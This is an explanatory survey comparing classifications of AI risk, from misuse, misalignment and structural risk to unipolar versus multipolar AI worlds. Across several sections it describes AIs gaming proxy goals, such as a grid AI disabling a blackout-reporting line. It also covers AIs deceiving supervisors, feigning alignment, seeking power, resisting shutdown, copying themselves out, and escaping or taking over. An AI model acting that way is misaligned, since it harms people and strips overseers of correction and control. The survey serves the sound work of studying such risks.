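# Where AI Risk Comes From: Competing Classifications, and What Changes with One Dominant AI or Many

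## Sources of risk, and worlds with one or many powerful AIs

People who study the harms AI can cause classify them by asking different questions. A company testing a model before release may ask whether the danger begins in the model or in the person using it, while a regulator may ask who is accountable. Researchers concerned with the longer run also ask how many powerful AI systems, or actors controlling such systems, there will be, and whether any one of them could overrule the rest. The answers affect how much damage a given fault can do. If one of many equally powerful systems has a badly chosen goal, it may do limited damage before somebody switches it off, but the same goal in a system that nobody can stop might determine everyone's future.

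### Source, hazard, event and harm

Writers on AI often use "risk" for the cause, the mishap and the damage, which makes their classifications hard to compare. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) distinguishes them using terms from risk management. A risk source is an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". A hazard is a potential source of harm, though in practice Chin uses the word only for the thing whose release starts the damage. An event is an occurrence or a change of circumstances, and a consequence is its effect on somebody's objectives. Chin does not define harm separately, but the examples (injury, financial loss, environmental damage, loss of autonomy) fit the ordinary sense of a bad consequence.

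Suppose an AI model is good at finding flaws in software. This skill is the hazard because an attacker can use it to exploit flaws, though an electricity company can also use it to find and repair them. An extortionist with access to the model and the company's habit of leaving old software unrepaired are also sources of risk. The event is an attack on the grid, and the harm is that a hospital loses power and patients die.

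The hazard is therefore one source of risk among several, and Chin concedes that identifying it is partly a matter of judgement. Separating the sources is still useful because each can be addressed differently. A developer can limit what the model can do, the electricity company can strengthen its defences, and the hospital can buy a generator. Separating them also helps avoid inferring the cause from the event alone. Chin points out that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could in theory conduct a cyberattack with no human involved. A blackout caused this way would look the same even though there was no extortionist to arrest.

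The chain fits sudden attacks and accidents best. When Chin applies it to international rivalry over AI, the hazard is a destabilised political situation, and almost anything might be the event. The carbon emissions of data centres accumulate slowly, without any single event.

Harms also differ in size. Chin calls a risk *catastrophic* if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An *existential* risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship, both taken from the philosopher Toby Ord. The dictatorship need not kill many people, but it requires a ruler whom nobody can remove, so the distribution of power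 is part of what makes it existential.

### Misuse and misalignment

The extortionist is a case of *misuse*, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and help with weapons as forms misuse could take.

A system that attacked the grid to pursue a goal nobody meant it to have would be a case of *misalignment*. The unintended goal can enter at two points. Developers train a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it so that it scores higher. In *outer misalignment*, the training objective (what the score measures) is wrong. For example, a boat-racing program that earns points for hitting targets along the course, and nothing extra for finishing, may score highest by circling one cluster of targets for ever.

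In *inner misalignment*, the objective is correct but the system learns a different goal that earned the same score during training. Suppose a program earns its reward by touching a coin, and in every training level the coin sits at the far right. A program that has learned to go right will score perfectly until someone moves the coin. The developers would need more varied training, or some way to see what the program had learned; rewriting the objective would not help.

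An AI can also cause harm through incompetence, even when it has the right goal. For example, a self-driving car might hit a pedestrian because its sensors failed.

### From unipolar states to unipolar AI

The terms *unipolar* and *multipolar* come from international relations, where scholars call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power. Writers on AI mostly use *multipolar* more loosely, for any world with more than one centre of power. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on polarity (Leo and Pablo, 2021) describes both usages and cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the looser one.

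They also set a much higher standard for unipolarity. For Bales, a world is unipolar only if one actor could do as it liked even if the rest of the world united against it. He therefore counts the years after the Cold War, which commentators often call America's unipolar moment, as multipolar, because other nations and some corporations kept enough power to check the American government. He holds that human civilisation has never had a unipolar period. If he is right, history offers only partial analogies to a unipolar world and no direct example.

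*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that nothing else could thwart. Bostrom would also count all advanced individuals and cultures together as a singleton if they came to hold the same basic values, even if no one gave orders to anyone.

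The same note describes one way a singleton might arise. A single agency could gain a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough, for instance in AI, and use it to keep others from catching up. *Superintelligence* later called such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, which a project or a machine has when its lead in technology and other resources is enough for complete world domination. This advantage need not lead to a singleton, because the holder might decline to use it.

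In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) asked an online reading group how large a lead dominance would require. The commenter JoshuaFox offered the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men overcame millions. Others objected that epidemics and local rebels were responsible for much of the Spanish success. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI might win the same way, by advising one human faction in a war among several, so the presence of allies does not disprove the advantage.

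JoshuaFox's other example, the American atomic monopoly of 1945, fared worse. The commenter Lumifer noted that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few cities would have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to do so. Larks thought that a government offered even odds of hegemony or destruction would probably refuse the gamble, while an AI with no aversion to risk might take it. The examples are too disputed to establish a threshold, but they suggest that the advantage depends on more than technology, including what the rivals can survive, who would help, and whether the holder is a whole country or a few people within it.

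An AI needs less power to cause a catastrophe than to take over the world. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), defines a *major strategic advantage* as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI with that much power might act too early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people. Sotala suggests that it might not even want to take over, and could simply be seeking more freedom to act or a position from which to resist stronger AIs. A world can therefore stay multipolar throughout and still suffer a catastrophe caused by one of its AIs.

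A *multipolar scenario*, in Bostrom's book, is one in which no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of the relevant chapter for the same reading group, notes that such a world could arise on its own or because people pursued it for safety. Predicting how it would develop requires knowing how the agents interact as well as what each of them wants. In Bostrom's leading example, which is economic, cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under light regulation and strong property rights. Human wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital receive all the income. This can happen without any machine being misaligned or seizing power.

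The book gives multipolar worlds little space, but the summary warns against taking this as a sign of consensus. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known advocate of the view that multipolar worlds are the more likely outcome. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few AIs compete in a more or less stable balance, from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many AIs. The second might be an orderly market society or a struggle for bare subsistence.

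### Four things to count

Polarity is a count, and writers on AI use at least four different units for it: AI systems, developers, states and sets of values.

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several will, through cooperation or conflict. They are counting AI systems, and that count can differ sharply from the number of developers. *Without specific countermeasures*, a scenario of how AI might take over, describes one company, "Magma", training one model, "Alex", which later runs as many copies. The scenario therefore has many AI systems but only one developer. Something similar is true of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

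States are a third unit, and at this level "unipolar" can cover opposite situations. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* uses the word both for a future in which AI laboratories work closely with a government or come under its ownership, and for one in which an AI escapes all control and becomes a singleton. People still rule in the first case, through one state, but not in the second. Nationalisation in one country also doesn't make the world unipolar, because it doesn't remove rival states.

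The fourth unit is the set of values. Bostrom's singleton by convergence contains many agents, perhaps many states, but only one set of basic goals. Conversely, two hostile armies could buy copies of the same model and use them against each other. The table shows how the four counts can differ.

| Situation | AI systems | Developers | States | Sets of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a thousand copies of its model | A thousand | One | One, with rivals abroad | One, if the copies share their goals |
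| A government absorbs every laboratory in its country | Many | One in that country | Several | Several |
| Two hostile armies use the same model | Many | One | Two | Two, if each copy serves its owner |
| Independently built AIs converge on the same goals | Many | Many | Many | One, among the AIs |
| An escaped AI overpowers everyone | One | None in control | None in control | One in control |

Which column matters depends on the source of risk. If the worry is a flaw in training, a thousand copies of one model offer little protection, since all of them may have it. If the worry is that a company's leaders will use their AI to seize power, protection depends on whether other developers and states are strong enough to stop them. Several developers now have models of comparable strength, which is some reassurance about a seizure of power but none about a flaw that their models share.

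Chin uses "polarity" in yet another sense, for whether a harm traces back to a single agent or emerges from the interaction of several. This describes how the harm is caused, not how power is distributed. For example, Chin classes the deliberate release of a biological weapon as a single-agent risk, though it could happen in a world with any number of powers.

### What others can do about a fault

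A list of risk sources should take these counts into account because the same fault can be more dangerous in some worlds than in others. Bostrom illustrates this by comparing a bad state with a bad singleton. If one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it. Some of its people can leave, inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it, and the example of happier countries may inspire reform. A singleton that governs the whole world has none of these protections unless it has deliberately kept some internal diversity.

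Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligent AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. In a unipolar world, there is then a ninety percent chance that the one dominant AI doesn't share them. In a world with a large population of such AIs, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The two philosophers think humanity's chances are better in the second world, though they allow that prolonged conflict among the AIs could harm people.

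This argument depends heavily on whether the AIs' alignment varies independently. If each of twenty AIs independently has a ten percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the twenty are copies of one model and all keep the same goals, the chance is still ten percent, because either all of them are aligned or none are. The calculation should therefore use the number of separately formed sets of values, which may be far smaller than the number of systems. Even the 88 percent is not a probability of survival, since a single aligned AI might be too weak to protect anyone.

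Other sources of risk, such as arms races, exist only where there are several powers. Bostrom favours a good singleton partly because it could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers might not. His examples include arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war. A power with no rivals would not be under pressure to deploy a weapon or an AI system before a rival does.

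## Internal and external causes

When an arms race pushes a government to deploy an AI weapon too early, the cause of the harm lies outside the AI system, among the people who build and own it. When a system has learned the wrong goal, the cause seems to lie inside it. Many classifications of AI risk start from this contrast because it suggests where to look for a remedy. Developers can repair a fault in the system, while a fault outside it may need a law, a treaty or a better-run company. But people also make whatever is inside an AI system, so anyone who sorts causes this way must decide how far back to trace them. Authors have decided this differently, so they disagree about some of the most discussed risks.

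### Yampolskiy's matrix

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) classifies dangerous AI systems by when they become dangerous and what makes them so. They can become dangerous before or after deployment, and the cause can be internal or external. Yampolskiy defines an internal cause narrowly, as a modification the system makes to itself. All other causes are external, and he divides them into deliberate human actions, side effects of poor design, and influences from the system's surroundings. The two timings and four types of cause combine into eight categories.

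| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose (external) | A tester sabotages software that is still in development | A hacker reverses a sign in the objective of a system meant to cure cancer, and it starts to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake (external) | Designers give the system a goal that conflicts with human values | The system mishears an order, or obeys one that its user had not thought through |
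| Environment (external) | Astronomers extract an unfriendly AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the single bit that kept the system friendly |
| Independently (internal) | A simple "seed" AI improves itself again and again and develops its own goals | A superhuman AI removes its built-in friendliness because it regards this as a bias |

The environmental cells hold the most exotic causes. Yampolskiy admits that the flipped bit is very unlikely to matter, but includes it because the probability is not zero. The row for mistakes contains most of what alignment researchers worry about, including bugs, badly weighted objectives, and the failure to build a system that lets its makers correct it or shut it down. It also includes an AI that kills people to protect itself, and one that was built only to answer questions but seizes extra computing power to answer them better.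 Neither system has to rewrite itself to behave this way, so these are not internal causes, though they may sound like it.

Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems could go in several cells, and he put each one where he thought it most likely to occur. For example, an AI that passes every test for years while waiting to seize power is in the "independently" row, although it might have had that plan since its designers trained it. He finds even the two stages hard to separate for self-improving systems, and suggests asking instead whether the AI has passed human ability yet.

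Whether something counts as a mistake can also depend on who is judging. Yampolskiy imagines the Islamic State building an AI that correctly enforces its version of religious law, and the West building one that correctly enforces liberal democracy. Each side might consider the other's system malevolent. He classifies both as design mistakes, even though each system does what its designers wanted.

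### Malevolence by design

Yampolskiy's main argument concerns the first row. He thinks an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can build in every other fault on the list. In his view, sceptics also can't dismiss this case with their common objection that the feared side effects depend on how engineers build the system and may never appear, because here the builder wants the system to do harm.

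The argument about built-in faults compares only the worst cases. If two systems are equally capable, a saboteur can make one at least as harmful as an accident could make the other. The comparison leaves out how often either will happen, and the systems may not be equally capable. An accident can occur in the richest developer's most advanced model, while a terrorist may have access only to an older, weaker one. Yampolskiy's ranking is therefore most convincing where anyone can obtain the best systems, or where the malicious person already controls them.

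Yampolskiy is pessimistic about defence once AI is widespread. Others had proposed that an early superintelligence might become a benevolent singleton and prevent anyone from creating malevolent AIs later. He thinks this might work but is very likely to fail, either because the systems arrive in the wrong order or because a singleton's powers would have practical limits. He adds that wars between AIs could be extremely dangerous to humanity. A benevolent AI that could fight a malevolent one, but not prevent it from arising, might therefore protect people poorly.

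Yampolskiy also notes that a group of collaborating AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe, and that the parts of a single AI might conflict over different sub-goals. He lists both under "independently, after deployment". The first fits badly there because the group can be dangerous without any member having modified itself. Each cell describes how one system went wrong, so the matrix has no natural place for a fault in the relations between systems. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later made the related objection that the matrix assumes a single creator with a single intent.

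### From cause to entity

Researchers tested the matrix most extensively when they used it to sort other people's lists of risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database, maintained at MIT and the University of Queensland, that collects risks from published classifications. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

To find the frameworks, the team searched an academic index and seven preprint servers in April 2024, followed citations in both directions, and asked experts what was missing. This produced 17,288 distinct records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices which records to show next, and stopped when relevant ones no longer appeared. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The team has since added another 31 that experts recommended. It copied out each risk as it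 appeared in the source document.

The researchers sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. They tried an existing classification on a sample, revised it where the sample did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They started from Yampolskiy's matrix because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. Their first version kept his division into internal and external causes and recorded intent and timing separately.

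The coders dropped the division between internal and external causes after the first round because they could not tell where a "cause" ended. The word seemed to include intent and timing as well. They had generally been recording who acted, the AI or a human, so they replaced "cause" with "actor". A reviewer then objected that "actor" blurred the difference between agents and tools (people kill with guns, but a gun is not an actor), and the team settled on "entity".

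The resulting scheme, which the team calls the Causal Taxonomy, gives each risk one value on each of three variables:

- *Entity* is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the risk. "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction of the two, and cases where the source is unclear.
- *Intent* is "intentional" if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if it is an unexpected one.
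- *Timing* is before or after deployment, with "other" for risks that span both stages or have no stated time.

About 86 percent of the entries gave enough information to classify. Of these, the coders attributed 42 percent to AI systems, 38 percent to humans and 20 percent to "other". They classified 35 percent of the risks as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional, and could not assign the remaining 30 percent to either. Thirteen percent of the risks arose before deployment, 62 percent after it, and 25 percent at both stages or at no stated time. The most common combination, at 18 percent, was a human intentionally causing harm with a deployed system, followed by an AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment, at 14 percent.

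These shares measure what authors write about, not how dangerous the risks are. Slattery and colleagues did not capture how likely or severe each risk is, so an entry about offensive chatbot answers counts as much as an entry about engineered pandemics. The database also includes both categories and sub-categories, so an author who divides fraud into six kinds contributes more entries than one who treats it as a single problem. Three of the frameworks are overlapping taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, and a risk that appears in all three can count three times.

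A risk may be rarely mentioned because it is new. Only 7 percent of the frameworks cover risks from interaction among AI systems, but most of the frameworks were written about language models, before systems that act on their own and interact with one another became a common concern. The classification is also uncertain, because a single person coded each risk and no outside group has checked whether it would code them the same way.

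Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements to address human decisions and technical standards to address the actions of AI systems. That may be sensible for a particular, identified risk, but the near-equal totals for humans and AI systems don't justify splitting a regulator's budget equally between them.

### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers only the largest dangers. It was written for the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and matches each of four sources of risk with a kind of cause.

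*Malicious use* is the intentional cause. One of their examples is a real counterpart to Yampolskiy's reversed sign. In 2022, researchers took an AI system that designed new drugs and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had designed 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including known ones such as the nerve agent VX. Somebody would still have had to make the chemicals, but the change to the system was simple.

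The *AI race* is the environmental or structural cause. Competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even though nobody wants the result. *Organisational risks* are the accidental cause. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI developers with the organisations behind the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. A developer might leak a dangerous model, let somebody steal it, or suppress warnings from its own staff.

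*Rogue AIs* are the internal cause. They include AIs that pursue a flawed objective to an extreme (which Hendrycks and colleagues call *proxy gaming*), AIs whose goals drift as their surroundings change, and AIs that seek power or deceive the people supervising them.

These four causes closely resemble Yampolskiy's four columns but cover different things. His "environment" consists of cosmic rays and alien signals, while here it consists of rivals. This makes the newer version far more useful for thinking about a world with several powers, because the number of powers affects competition but not cosmic rays. The "internal" category has changed even more. It no longer requires an AI to modify itself, and its main examples now include flawed goals, which Yampolskiy classed as design mistakes.

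Hendrycks and colleagues chose sources of risk that "warrant intervention", and their proposed remedies help explain the grouping. To reduce malicious use, they propose restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable for damage. They propose safety regulation and international coordination to address AI races, and audits and better information security to prevent accidents. For rogue AIs, they mainly propose technical research, because they consider controlling such systems a more technical problem than the other three.

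*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* does not trace every cause back to the same point. It classes the deliberate release of an uncontrolled AI agent as malicious use, even though the agent then acts on its own. If a company leaks the same agent by accident, it classes the source as organisational. In both cases, it attributes the risk to the people who let the agent out. But when an AI exploits a flawed objective, it attributes the risk to the AI rather than to the people who wrote the objective.

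### China's inherent, application and derivative risks

The Chinese government's main technical guidance on AI safety makes a similar distinction. It comes from TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* traced risks to "inherent technical flaws as well as misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI", and so divided them into risks inherent in the technology and risks in its application. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, keeps both classes and adds *derivative* risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, these are the wider effects of large-scale AI use, such as lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies.

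The framework is not binding, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in effect.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples of all three classes, though it wrongly dates the three-way split to version 1.0 of the framework. Inherent risks include biased training data and opaque reasoning. Application risks include deepfake scams and help for people seeking knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Derivative risks include unemployment, students losing their creativity, and an AI that becomes self-aware and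 escapes human control. Hendrycks and colleagues would put the escaping AI at the opposite end, as an internal risk.

A risk's class does not determine its remedy either. A terrorist who learns about weapons from a chatbot is misusing it, which makes this a risk of application. But one countermeasure Sheehan and Singer report is keeping sensitive weapons material out of the training data, which changes the model itself. The misuse requires both a person with bad intentions and a model that has the knowledge, and a government can try to remove either.

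In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, the Chinese researchers Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the risks of language models to both an internal trigger, the model's complexity, and an external one, its interaction with the outside world. They grade risks as high, medium or low by adapting a scoring method from software security, whereas the MIT database does not rate seriousness. TC260 has also introduced five grades, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. These grades do not depend on whether the risk is inherent or derivative.

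### One badly chosen goal

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI that will prevent blackouts. The developer measures blackouts by how many customers report one, and trains the system to keep that number low. After the company installs it, the system disables the reporting line because that is the easiest way to lower the number. A blackout then goes unreported, repairs start late, and several people who depend on medical equipment at home die.

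For Yampolskiy this is an external cause, because the designers chose the wrong measure before deployment. He might also put it in the cell for mistakes after deployment, which covers misaligned goals that nobody had detected earlier. It would be internal only if the AI had rewritten its own objective.

Hendrycks and colleagues' classification treats the same system as a case of proxy gaming, with an internal cause. The Chinese framework would probably count the flaw as an inherent risk, since that class includes faults in algorithms. If the AI then resisted every attempt to switch it off, the case would begin to resemble the loss of human control that Geopolitechs lists as a derivative risk.

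In the MIT database, the cause assigned to a risk depends on how somebody describes the case. "The developer chose a poor measure" suggests a human entity, no intent, and a time before deployment. "The AI disabled the reporting line to improve its score" suggests an AI entity, intent, and a time after deployment. Authors use the second kind of description far more often. Among the entries about AIs that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the coders classed 51 percent as intentional acts by an AI and only 4 percent as unintentional acts by humans, the combination closest to Yampolskiy's reading. Yet Slattery and colleagues say in their definition of this group of risks that humans may introduce the behaviour during design and development.

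The label "intentional" is confusing here because the developer did not want the line disabled. It fits only because disabling the line was an expected result of the goal the AI was pursuing. A reader who assumed that every intentional risk in the database was misuse would therefore mistake many cases of misalignment for misuse.

These researchers could agree about what happened to the electricity company and still classify the cause differently. Yampolskiy asks how the system came to be dangerous, which leads back to the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues look for problems that still need solving, and a developer willing to train a better system may not know how to specify or check the right goal. Calling the cause external makes it easier to see that somebody chose the measure, perhaps in a hurry, while calling it internal draws attention to the fact that honest and careful people could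 have ended up with the same system.

### Where to draw the boundary

The distinction between internal and external causes is most useful as a guide to what an inspection could find. If the electricity company's AI would still disable the reporting line with different managers, customers and competitors, then testing the AI by itself might reveal the problem, and the repair must change either the AI or what it has access to. If the danger would disappear along with a reckless manager or an aggressive competitor, the same tests could miss it. On this reading, a fault that is now in the AI is internal, regardless of who put it there.

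The line between internal and external causes is therefore a poor guide to blame. A developer who trains a system on a bad measure may be responsible for the resulting deaths even though the fault is now in the AI. The line is also not enough to predict how much harm to expect, since that depends partly on whether anyone can stop the system.

Self-improvement makes even the origin of a fault hard to identify. If a model introduces an error while writing part of its successor's training program, the error does not clearly fit either category under Yampolskiy's definition. It resembles self-modification because the model changed the system that will replace it, but it also resembles a design mistake because the developers accepted and ran the program.

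The number of AI systems also affects which causes are external. A single dominant AI has no rivals to act as external causes, though its designers and anyone who controls it still can. With many AIs, a fault inside one is an external cause for the others. Sheehan and Singer describe a form of this in the Chinese framework's treatment of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. A defect in one widely used model can spread to all the systems built on it. The defect is internal for the model's original developer but comes from a supplier for everyone who builds on the model.

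Yampolskiy's group of individually safe AIs is even harder to classify, because the answer depends on where we draw the boundary. The danger is internal to the group as a whole, but we would find nothing unsafe in any one member.

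## Misuse, accident and structure

A group of people can also cause a disaster that none of them intended or could have prevented alone. For years the usual classification of AI risk left out such disasters, because it divided harms into misuse and *accidents*, where an AI system does something its makers did not intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts should also look at *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape how people build and use AI. Many later classifications have a similar third category, but its contents vary.

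### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of misuse include faking a video for political ends and turning a drone into a bomb that finds its own target. Their typical example of an accident is a self-driving car that crashes because it misinterprets its surroundings. They found both categories useful, but thought each draws attention to the last step before the harm, and therefore to remedies such as punishing the culprit or making the system more robust. The chain of causes is often much longer, with more places to intervene.

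They illustrate this with the European railways of 1914, which ran as their designers intended and which nobody misused. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though most governments thought they were defending themselves.

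Each of the three perspectives has its own test, based on what would have happened if somebody had behaved differently. A harm looks like misuse if changing one malicious person's motives, or removing that person's access to the technology, would have made it much less likely. It looks like an accident if a more careful or competent engineer would have made it much less likely. The cause is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would have left the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

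The influence runs in both directions. AI can change the structure, for example by helping one country track another's missiles and submarines. The second country might then fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so escalate first in a crisis. AI would have made nuclear war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Structure can also shape AI, as in the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

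The Uber case also shows that the test's result can depend on whether it is applied to a single event or a whole class of events. One team of engineers could probably have prevented this death by leaving the brake enabled. But the structural explanation is stronger for the wider risk, because other engineers under the same pressure might have taken a different shortcut.

### How later schemes use the division

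*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system at least as good as the top one percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The risks it lists are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its definition of structural risk extends the earlier test by Dafoe, who is a co-author. A harm is structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

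The plan divides the old category of accidents according to what the AI knew. In a mistake, the AI does not realise that it is causing harm. It might overload a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against the developer's intent, perhaps by giving its supervisors a convincing answer that it knows is wrong. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" broadly enough to include an AI that has come to believe, through training, that some harmful action is good. Mistakes and misalignment may be hard to tell apart after something has gone wrong because, in their view, the methods for reading a model's reasoning were still too immature to check whether it is only pretending to be aligned.

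Shah and colleagues separate these risks because different remedies work for each. Against a malicious user, a developer can restrict access, watch for suspicious requests and guard the model against theft. Against a misaligned AI, the developer can supervise training better and then treat the finished system like an employee it does not trust. The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to prevent most severe ones. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create.

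They also do not claim that the four areas cover everything or exclude one another. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The definition of misuse also has a gap, because it requires the user to act against the developer's wishes. If the head of an AI company used its system to seize power with the company's backing, this would not count as misuse.

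Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote for governments. The series began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contributed to this edition, which summarises the evidence without recommending policies. It sorts risks into three categories:

- *Malicious use* covers crime and fraud with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
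- *Malfunctions* covers both unreliable behaviour, such as inventing facts, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.
- *Systemic risks* result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The 2026 edition discusses effects on jobs and on people's ability to make informed choices.

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks by how widely people use AI, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by looking for incentives that push people towards harm. Mass unemployment could fit both definitions, but a race between two laboratories fits only the second, since it can be dangerous before anyone has deployed the resulting systems widely. Bengio and colleagues treat the pressure to put speed ahead of safety as an obstacle to managing risk and don't give it a separate category.

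Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage too. They left these to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, so the omission doesn't imply that these problems have become less serious.

European law gives "systemic" another meaning. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act applies it to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act, though it would count as malicious use in the international report. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists systemic risks separately from their sources. This avoids a problem in the other schemes, where some categories are causes and others are effects. Several sources can contribute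 to one risk, and each may lead to other risks as well.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter written for the French Center for AI Safety, classifies risks by who or what is primarily responsible. Responsibility lies with the people using AI as a tool in cases of misuse, and with the AI system in cases of misalignment. In systemic risks, such as the concentration of power or people's growing dependence on AI, responsibility is spread among so many actors that the usual ways of holding someone accountable fail.

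The chapter classes races, accidents, corporate indifference and failures of coordination as *risk amplifiers*, which make all the other risks more likely and more severe. Accidents are therefore a contributing cause rather than a main category. The chapter also splits what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure into systemic risks, which are the harmful social outcomes, and amplifiers, which include most of the pressures behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues had counted the AI race as a source of catastrophe in its own right.

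Grey and Segerie rate severity separately. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 800 million people, a tenth of the world's population, whereas Chin's examples of catastrophes start at several million deaths. A disaster that killed several million people could therefore count as catastrophic in Chin's classification but not in Grey and Segerie's.

| Scheme | Purpose | People who mean harm | AI that behaves wrongly | Incentives and wider effects | Set aside |
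|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Plan one company's technical safety work | Misuse | Misalignment, if the AI knew; a mistake, if it did not | Structural risks | Mistakes and structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Summarise evidence for governments | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks | Bias, privacy, copyright, environmental damage |
| Grey and Segerie | Teach the subject and show where to intervene | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risks, with races and indifference as amplifiers | Remedies, which other chapters cover |

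### Sources of existential risk

Classifications that cover only existential risk rely much less on the division between misuse and accident. By June 2019 Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, had drawn up an open list of sources of that risk. He wanted the list to be complete enough that, if nothing on it happened, most of the existential risk from AI would be gone, as far as anyone could tell. Daniel Kokotajlo later became its co-author, and by August 2021 the list had grown from 26 entries to 35.

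The entries vary widely and include an accidental minus sign in front of an AI's objective, extortion between AIs, computing power that is too cheap, and mistakes in moral philosophy. Several are hard to place under misuse, accident or structure. Suppose people build an AI that does exactly what they want and use it to permanently lock in their current moral beliefs. Those beliefs might be badly wrong even though nobody was malicious, the AI worked as intended and no rival was putting them under pressure. Grey and Segerie would call this a systemic risk, but a careful and peaceful world government could make the same mistake.

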